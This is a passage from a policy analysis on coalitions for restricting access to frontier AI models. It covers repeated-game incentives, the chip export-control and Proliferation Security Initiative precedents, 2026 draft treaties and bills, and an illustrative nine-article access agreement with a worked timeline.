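Since no contract can cover everything, Hart concentrates on who has the right to make the decisions that a contract doesn't settle. If a power plant buys the mine that supplies it, the plant no longer has to fear a price rise, but the mine's manager has less reason to develop new ideas because the plant's owner can take some of the gains. Giving governments or partners control over a developer's models could weaken the developer's incentives in the same way.

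In research cited by Hart, Kaplan and Strömberg found that venture capital contracts often give investors full control of a start-up if it performs badly and leave more control with the founder if it does well. An AI coalition could adopt a similar compromise by letting a developer manage access in normal times and having an outside body decide after a serious safeguard failure.

### A repeated game with growing stakes

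A simple game shows when members have reason to stay loyal. Suppose two developers have agreed to restrict their most dangerous models and must choose again with each model generation. They get these payoffs in the first round:

- R = 3 for each developer if both keep the agreement.
- T = 5 for a developer that breaks it while the other keeps it.
- P = 1 for each developer once both have abandoned it.

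If either developer cheats, both abandon the agreement for good from the next round. Let d be the discount factor, or how much a developer values a payoff next round relative to the same payoff now. Let g be the factor by which all payoffs grow each round, and q the probability that the coalition survives to the next round if nobody cheats. For simplicity, an outside shock that ends the coalition also ends all payoffs, whether or not anyone has cheated.

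Multiplying these three numbers gives x = dgq. Keeping the agreement is worth R + Rx + Rx² + …, which equals R/(1 − x), and cheating is worth T + Px/(1 − x). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when x is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. These formulas require x to be below 1, because otherwise the sums grow without limit.

| Discount factor (d) | Growth (g) | Chance of survival (q) | dgq | Does cooperation hold? |
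|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.43 | No |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.97 | Yes |

Growth of 20% per round keeps a coalition together that would otherwise fail, because it makes future cooperation more valuable compared with cheating today. But if the coalition's chance of survival falls from 50% to 40%, it fails even with that growth, because members who expect it to collapse soon have little reason to give up an immediate gain.

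This version of the game favors the coalition because all the payoffs grow together. A new generation of models may instead make it especially profitable to release first. If T rises to 8 while R and P stay the same, x must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If the other developer takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the cheater gets the higher payoff twice, so x² must be at least 0.5, which means x must again be at least 0.71. If detection takes four rounds, x must be at least 0.84. METR's public review of Anthropic's August risk report appeared about one and a half model generations after the date the report covered, so delays of this length are realistic.

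Arms control became easier when detection improved. According to Fearon, the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was attractive partly because each superpower could easily tell if the other had resumed testing. Satellites later made it possible to monitor limits on missiles. No comparable tool lets outsiders see what an AI developer is training or running on its own computers.

### Forgiveness and the size of the group

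The game also relies on a threat of permanent punishment that members may not want to carry out, because after someone cheats, everyone would gain by making a new agreement and starting again. If members can foresee this, the threat is not credible, according to an account of the theory published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

In the example, suppose members forgive a cheater after one round of punishment. The cheater gains 2 at once and loses 2x in the next round. Since x is below 1, one round is never enough to deter cheating. Two rounds are enough if x is at least 0.62. An AI coalition would find it hard to punish a leading developer even for that long, because it would lose access to the developer's models and to the developer's information about new dangers.

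*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what size of group can solve this problem when no outside authority can enforce an agreement, including cases where members can renegotiate after someone cheats. In one simulation that FAO published, rich countries pay to conserve species in poorer ones. The simulation calculates the gains from cooperation for 20 countries, in arbitrary units.

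| Gains from full cooperation | Largest group that can sustain it |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71 countries |
| 1.7 | 23 countries |
| 124 | 7 countries |
| 1,823 | 3 countries |

The pattern arises because each country in a large group is responsible for only a small part of the problem, so the others can credibly threaten it with only a small punishment. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but Nordhaus also found in his work on climate clubs that only very small groups were stable without penalties.

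FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* compares the theory with real treaties. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had only four parties and worked well. If one broke the rules and the others could not agree on a remedy, any party could end the treaty, and all four would lose.

Many countries agreed to large cuts under the Montreal Protocol, but it is a weak counterexample because the United States had little reason to cheat. A 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $1,373 billion in benefits even if no other country took part.

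AI security includes tasks of both kinds. A company gains from fixing its own software regardless of what others do, so a coalition to find and share flaws can be large. Developers are much more tempted to avoid holding back a profitable model, so an agreement to hold models back will probably need to start with the few developers or governments that matter most.

### Three countries and chipmaking tools

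The restrictions on selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China are a good test of a small coalition. Most of this equipment comes from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The US government acted first, on 7 October 2022, and CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* describes this as a major diplomatic gamble. The United States could reshape China's chip industry alone for a while, but Japanese and Dutch companies might eventually have sold China the equipment that US companies no longer could.

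The three governments reached an agreement on 27 January 2023, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). They did not announce it, and Swanson's *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (2023) relied on people familiar with the talks. A&O Shearman's *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China* dates the first detailed Dutch plan to 9 March.

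| Step | Date | Days after the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| The United States issues its rule | 7 October 2022 | 0 |
| The three governments agree | 27 January 2023 | 112 |
| The Netherlands publishes its plan | 9 March 2023 | 153 |
| Japan's controls take effect | 23 July 2023 | 289 |
| Dutch controls take effect | 1 September 2023 | 329 |

Reaching the agreement took less than four months. Turning it into law took about six more months in Japan and seven in the Netherlands. The whole process took 329 days, which is faster than a typical Wassenaar update but spans more than four of Anthropic's model generations.

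The partners were no faster in a later round. In October 2023, the United States extended its controls to some older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, made by the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands introduced its own licensing for those machines in September 2024, again almost 11 months later. In December 2024, the United States added more controls on chipmaking tools but exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some rules on equipment made abroad, rewarding them for having their own controls.

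The coalition's three governments have stayed together despite the cost to their companies, as one would expect from Barrett's theory, given how small the group is. The coalition's effect on China is harder to judge. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that three years of restrictions on chips and tools pushed China to develop cheaper AI, and that the gap with American models narrowed. But the gap might have narrowed even faster without the restrictions, so the narrowing alone does not show that they failed.

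The partners also had more time to agree on controls for chipmaking tools than an AI coalition would have. Lithography machines are extremely hard to copy, so an 11-month delay did not make the controls pointless, but cyber abilities typically spread in four to seven months.

### Stopping ships without a treaty

The Proliferation Security Initiative is a looser coalition that has lasted much longer. In December 2002, Spanish forces stopped a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, but the United States let it continue because it had no clear legal basis for seizing the cargo. President George W. Bush announced the initiative on 31 May 2003. Only 96 days later, on 4 September, its 11 founding members agreed on a statement of principles.

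The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or budget of its own. Members promise to use their existing laws to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. They also share information and hold joint exercises. More than 100 states have endorsed its principles.

The Proliferation Security Initiative grew quickly because it required little of governments. Its principles created no new right to board foreign ships on the high seas, so the United States had to negotiate separate boarding agreements with countries where many ships are registered, including Liberia and Panama. China has never joined. The initiative's results are hard to check because governments keep most operations secret. American officials credited it with the seizure of nuclear equipment on its way to Libya in October 2003, but critics replied that the operation grew out of earlier intelligence work.

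The initiative has stayed relevant partly because its task changes slowly. Whatever the weapon, its members need to find the suspicious cargo and work out which country can stop it. An AI coalition could take the same approach to stolen model weights, using agreed contacts and regular exercises. The approach would work less well for deciding who should have access to each new model, because members would have to reach a new decision every few months.

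### Allies look for alternatives

Foreign partners learned in June that the US government could cut off their access overnight. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The think tank, which promotes cooperation between Europe and the United States, found that trust between European and American cyber defenders remained strong after years of working together, but governments had begun to reconsider their dependence on American models.

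Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries can either build on American models that they might lose at any time, or use domestic and open models, many of them Chinese, that are somewhat less capable and carry other risks. Froman also lists competing explanations for the ban, including that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful version of the model without White House permission. If that is true, the dispute was partly about which allies could join.

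On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present all three as responses to the ban. The marketing was clearly a response, but no one could have developed these models in a day or two, so the ban probably affected when they were released and how they were promoted more than whether they were built.

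The same caution applies to usage. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser reported this less than three weeks after the ban began, so most of the increase must have come earlier. Low prices are a more likely cause than the ban, which gave customers another reason to make a switch that many were already making.

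Europe's governments are also trying to build their own systems. RUSI points to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and to a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. It doubts such efforts will bring real independence. They will also take years, so American developers can probably keep most allied partners for now. The larger danger to a restriction is that some allies will settle for downloadable models, which nobody can withdraw, and then have little reason to help restrict anything.

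Allies may be able to bargain for more reliable access. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain. It recommends a dedicated coalition of such countries, because existing export-control groups have too many members and update their lists too slowly. At the G7 summit in France, at about the time of the ban, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also called for an American-led coalition with binding rules. The chipmaking agreement suggests that such a group could reach a deal within months, but that national laws would follow slowly.

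### Where the 2026 groups were fast

The AI arrangements of 2026 moved faster than any treaty. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in 56 days, while the fastest of the treaty procedures compared earlier needs about nine months. But most of Glasswing's speed came from having one decision-maker. Anthropic chose the partners and set the terms, so the partners did not have to agree on anything. When three governments coordinated their laws on chipmaking tools, they took almost 11 months, longer than the fastest treaty procedure.

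| Task | What happened | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks | Very well |
| Adding defenders | Membership roughly quadrupled in 56 days | Well, despite White House objections |
| Fixing a reported jailbreak | Anthropic, Amazon and the US government reviewed the evidence, and Anthropic added a new safeguard | Quickly, but only after the government had cut off all users |
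| Patching the flaws | Partners found flaws faster than people could verify and fix them | Too slowly |
| Keeping foreign members | Approved US organisations regained Mythos 5 before foreign partners did | Poorly |
| Agreeing on how serious a jailbreak is | Companies began drafting a common scale after the ban | Too late for the June dispute |
| Limiting models outside the group | Chinese developers kept releasing open-weight models | Not at all |

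The groups did best at practical work members already wanted to do, and worst when a member had to give something up or when a government and a developer disagreed about who was in charge. Glasswing had no procedure for either situation. Such disputes become more frequent when capabilities grow faster, and the repeated game suggests that even a valuable coalition will fail if its members stop expecting it to survive these disputes.

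In April, Anthropic suggested an independent body that would bring together private and public organisations. Such a body could detect broken promises sooner, keep working if one company and one government fell out, and decide questions that the original terms left open.

Creating it would be harder than creating Glasswing. Members would expect to live with its rules for years, so by Fearon's reasoning they would bargain harder over seats, votes and money. Giving it a narrow first task would leave them less to fight over. It could start by scoring jailbreaks, since Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already working on a common scale. It would take on decisions about access only after both developers and governments trusted its scores.

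## What would a complete set of rules look like?

A standing body for access decisions would need written rules for changing its own terms, and several published proposals contain such rules. None of them is mainly about who may use a new model, but they show how drafters have tried to make revision fast enough to keep up with AI.

### A treaty with a 30-day emergency power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause a catastrophe if built with present methods. MIRI promoted the draft again in its *Summary* (2026).

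The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need none. People could keep using models that already exist, so the treaty would do little about a dangerous model once a developer had trained it.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. Below it, a director-general would run a technical body that tests models and proposes changes to the limits. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general could change the compute limits immediately. After 30 days, the change would need the Council's approval to continue.

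This lets an emergency revision take effect before the two governments approve it, which makes it faster than any treaty procedure now in use. But either government could cancel the revision by not approving it by day 30.

Amendments to the main text would take effect as soon as the Council agreed to them, without ratification. The other parties could recommend amendments but not vote on them. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty, and the drafters accept that this interval may be too long. More efficient training would weaken the compute limits between reviews.

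To prevent this, the draft also bans research into better training methods. Such a ban could be hard to defend in American courts. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", an advance ban on speech that courts presume unconstitutional.

The draft gives states a strong reason to join, because only parties to it could run large groups of AI chips, and only under supervision. The threshold is 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable such chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement like this.

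### Replacing the "voluntary" system in the United States

American proposals since June 2026 mostly respond to the ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the unpublished framework that followed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government influences the standards, the early users and the release date. The left-leaning think tank gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly approving one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the framework is unpublished.

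The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Mark and Scher also think a government approval system would need a new law, because American courts expect Congress to authorise major policies clearly. Maldonado would write the June executive order into law, add a public rating system for jailbreaks like the one for software flaws, and exempt some academic and small-business research.

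The most detailed bill is *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, had objected in June to officials deciding access company by company. The bill would let the commerce secretary restrict a model that presents an imminent risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An order could restrict only certain users or uses instead of the whole model.

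A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on current facts. Without renewal, a restriction could last up to 135 days, or about four and a half months, near the low end of the four-to-seven-month diffusion lag for cyber abilities.

Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once they were met. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, so a developer could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

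The bill has several weaknesses:

- Apart from constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. The June ban lasted 18 days, so a similar order could begin and end before a judge could consider it.
- The bill would bar officials from using other powers to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign spying, might still be able to send an export-control letter.
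- According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

Its reporting deadlines suit AI better. The largest developers would have to hire licensed independent verifiers, who would report at least every six months. A verifier would have seven days to report that a new ability had invalidated an earlier assessment, and 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the secretary.

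A rival bill would instead let Homeland Security order developers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile them, because the FRONTIER Act excludes other laws that do not expressly refer to its emergency powers. Neither seems close to passing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

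### The case against any standing regime

Critics can object that a permanent procedure for restricting models makes restrictions permanent too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the June order gives any later administration a tool to use against a company it finds inconvenient. The bills would limit that tool but also make it respectable. The FRONTIER Act does not cap the number of renewals, so a 90-day order could continue for years if officials kept making new findings.

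Standing rules can also protect established companies. Under the MIRI draft, companies that had trained powerful models before the ban could keep selling them, while a newcomer would find it very hard to train an equally powerful one. The FRONTIER Act is fairer to newcomers because it requires independent verifiers only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But it also overrides some state laws on AI safety, which benefits developers of every size. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have ended this override after three years, but the introduced bill has no end date for it.

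These are good reasons to limit renewals and publish admission criteria, but they are less convincing as reasons to have no regime, because the improvised arrangements of 2026 also restricted models and favoured large, well-connected companies. The R Street Institute itself wants frameworks that are "durable and predictable". Written rules make it easier to restrain a government that can already cut off a model with a letter.

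### A one-page model agreement

The rules below are an illustration that no government or company has proposed. The members are three AI developers and three governments. An "ordinary vote" needs the support of two-thirds of the developers and two-thirds of the governments, or two of each. The rules leave emergencies to national law.

1. **Common duties.** Members protect model weights, log the use of restricted models and answer the assessor's questions. These duties have no end date. Changing any of these nine articles requires every member's consent.
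2. **Annex.** A published annex lists the dangerous abilities, the trigger level for each, the safeguard tests and the access tiers. Members vote on a proposed change within 14 days. If it passes an ordinary vote, it binds everyone 14 days later.
3. **Trigger.** Developers give AISI each new or significantly improved model 21 days before release. AISI uses two independent tests. If either reaches the trigger level, the developer keeps the weights private. If both do, only approved partners may use the model, with full safeguards. If AISI cannot report in time, CAISI has ten more days to do so.
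4. **Terms.** Within 14 days of that report, members decide by ordinary vote which partners may use the model with fewer safeguards.
5. **Interim rule.** Until members agree on terms, approved partners have the model with full safeguards only. Terms for older models do not change.
6. **Expiry.** A restriction on hosted access ends after 90 days. Members can renew it once, for 90 days, by ordinary vote and only after AISI publishes new evidence. Expiry opens only the version with full safeguards. The weights stay private until an ordinary vote releases them.
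7. **Early end.** Hosted access opens within seven days if AISI finds that the safeguards pass their tests, or that anyone can download a model with the same dangerous abilities. AISI answers a request for such a finding within 14 days.
8. **Admission.** An independent panel approves partners within 30 days under published criteria: what they protect, how they secure their access and how many accounts they need. Approval lasts a year. New members join by ordinary vote and accept the current annex.
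9. **Exit.** A partner may leave at once. A member gives 30 days' notice, after which its new models are free of these rules, but restrictions on its earlier models run their course. It receives no confidential reports after giving notice, and its duties to keep logs and secrets continue.

An annex change takes at most 28 days, or a little over a third of the average gap between Anthropic's releases. AISI is the assessor because it has the best public record of testing, and CAISI is the reserve because AISI's access proved uncertain in September.

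### Three models in ten months

Suppose developers A, B and C each submit a model to AISI, 75 days apart. Day 0 is the day A submits Model 1.

| Day | What happens | Article | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A submits Model 1 | 3 | Nobody |
| 21 | Both tests reach the trigger level, so only approved partners may use Model 1 | 3 | Nobody |
| 35 | Members let some partners use Model 1 with fewer safeguards | 4 | Two developers or two governments |
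| 75 | B submits Model 2 | 3 | Nobody |
| 96 | Both tests reach the trigger level, so only approved partners may use Model 2 | 3 | Nobody |
| 110 | Members fail to agree on terms, and partners keep full safeguards | 5 | Nobody |
| 111 | The restriction on Model 1 expires | 6 | Nobody, because renewal has failed |
| 150 | C submits Model 3 | 3 | Nobody |
| 171 | Both tests reach the trigger level, so only approved partners may use Model 3 | 3 | Nobody |
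| 180 | Members agree on terms for Model 2 and renew its restriction to day 276 | 4 and 6 | Two developers or two governments |
| 185 | Members agree on terms for Model 3 | 4 | Two developers or two governments |
| 261 | Members renew the restriction on Model 3 to day 351 | 6 | Two developers or two governments |
| 290 | An outside company releases a similar open-weight model, and C asks AISI to compare them | 7 | Nobody |
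| 304 | AISI finds that the two models have the same dangerous abilities | 7 | Nobody |
| 311 | The public gets hosted access to Model 3 | 7 | Nobody |

With Model 1, the restriction begins without a vote. If A thinks the trigger level is too low, it can propose a higher one, but the change would need an ordinary vote and could take up to 28 days. If A's safeguards are still poor on day 111, it can withhold the model, because the agreement allows but does not require a release.

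The members disagree over Model 2 because two governments want to deny foreign partners the version with fewer safeguards. Under the interim rule, foreign partners still have the ordinary version, so the dispute does not cut anyone off completely. But every security team must wait 70 days, from day 110 to day 180, for the version most useful to it. Teams that already use Model 1 with fewer safeguards can keep using it.

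The delay also gives the developers leverage. Two of them refuse to renew the restriction on Model 1 while the governments hold out, so it expires on day 111. The governments compromise on day 180, six days before the restriction on Model 2 would expire in the same way. If the restriction had continued by default, the developers would have been under pressure to give in instead.

The open-weight rival to Model 3 appears 140 days after C submitted its model, within the usual range for cyber abilities. Members who wanted to keep the restriction could try to change the annex, but even a change proposed on day 290 would not take effect until day 318, a week too late. Model 3's weights still stay private unless an ordinary vote releases them. This is sensible because AISI has compared only the abilities listed in the annex, and Model 3 may be more dangerous in some other way.

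AISI could also be wrong about the rival model, but C could still withdraw hosted access to Model 3.

### Where the clauses conflict

A short expiry does not work well when any member can veto a renewal, because a single refusal would end the restriction. If each of the six members had a 95% chance of supporting a renewal, independently of the others, all six would agree about 74% of the time, while an ordinary vote would pass about 99% of the time. With an 80% chance, the figures would be 26% and 80%. The MIRI draft has the same problem with two countries, since an emergency limit lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it.

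Drafters therefore have to choose who wins a deadlock. The illustration keeps the short expiry and gives up the veto, but a government may refuse to join if others can outvote it on national security. If it will join only with a veto, a single six-month term would at least mean there is no renewal for it to block.

**A secret trigger conflicts with published admission rules.** An organisation can't show that it needs a model without knowing which dangers the restriction is meant to address. But if the published rules favour companies that run industrial control systems, readers can infer that the model can probably attack such systems. Publishing everything would also make the tests easier to cheat.

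Letting outsiders check decisions means giving up some protection against cheating. The annex publishes the abilities and trigger levels, while AISI can keep the individual tasks secret. Developers would still know which abilities to hide, so one of the two tests should draw on logs of the developer's own work. The FRONTIER Act gives officials a reason not to publish their methods. The commerce secretary must prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the secretary has published relevant methods, so officials could avoid the work by publishing none.

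Letting members leave easily is hard to combine with sharing secrets. A member could collect months of reports about jailbreaks and unpatched flaws, then give notice. Article 9 would stop new reports and require the member to keep the old ones secret, but the member's staff would still remember them.

Members must either share less or make leaving harder. Scher and colleagues make leaving harder by requiring a year's notice and the loss of AI chips. They suggest that the United States and China could even install switches to permanently disable each other's chips. Few developers would accept a year's notice, so an access agreement should probably keep exit easy and have members share less. Members could send their reports to AISI, which would pass each one only to the developers whose models or software it affects. Developers would then learn more slowly from one another's failures, and AISI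 would become a more attractive target for thieves.
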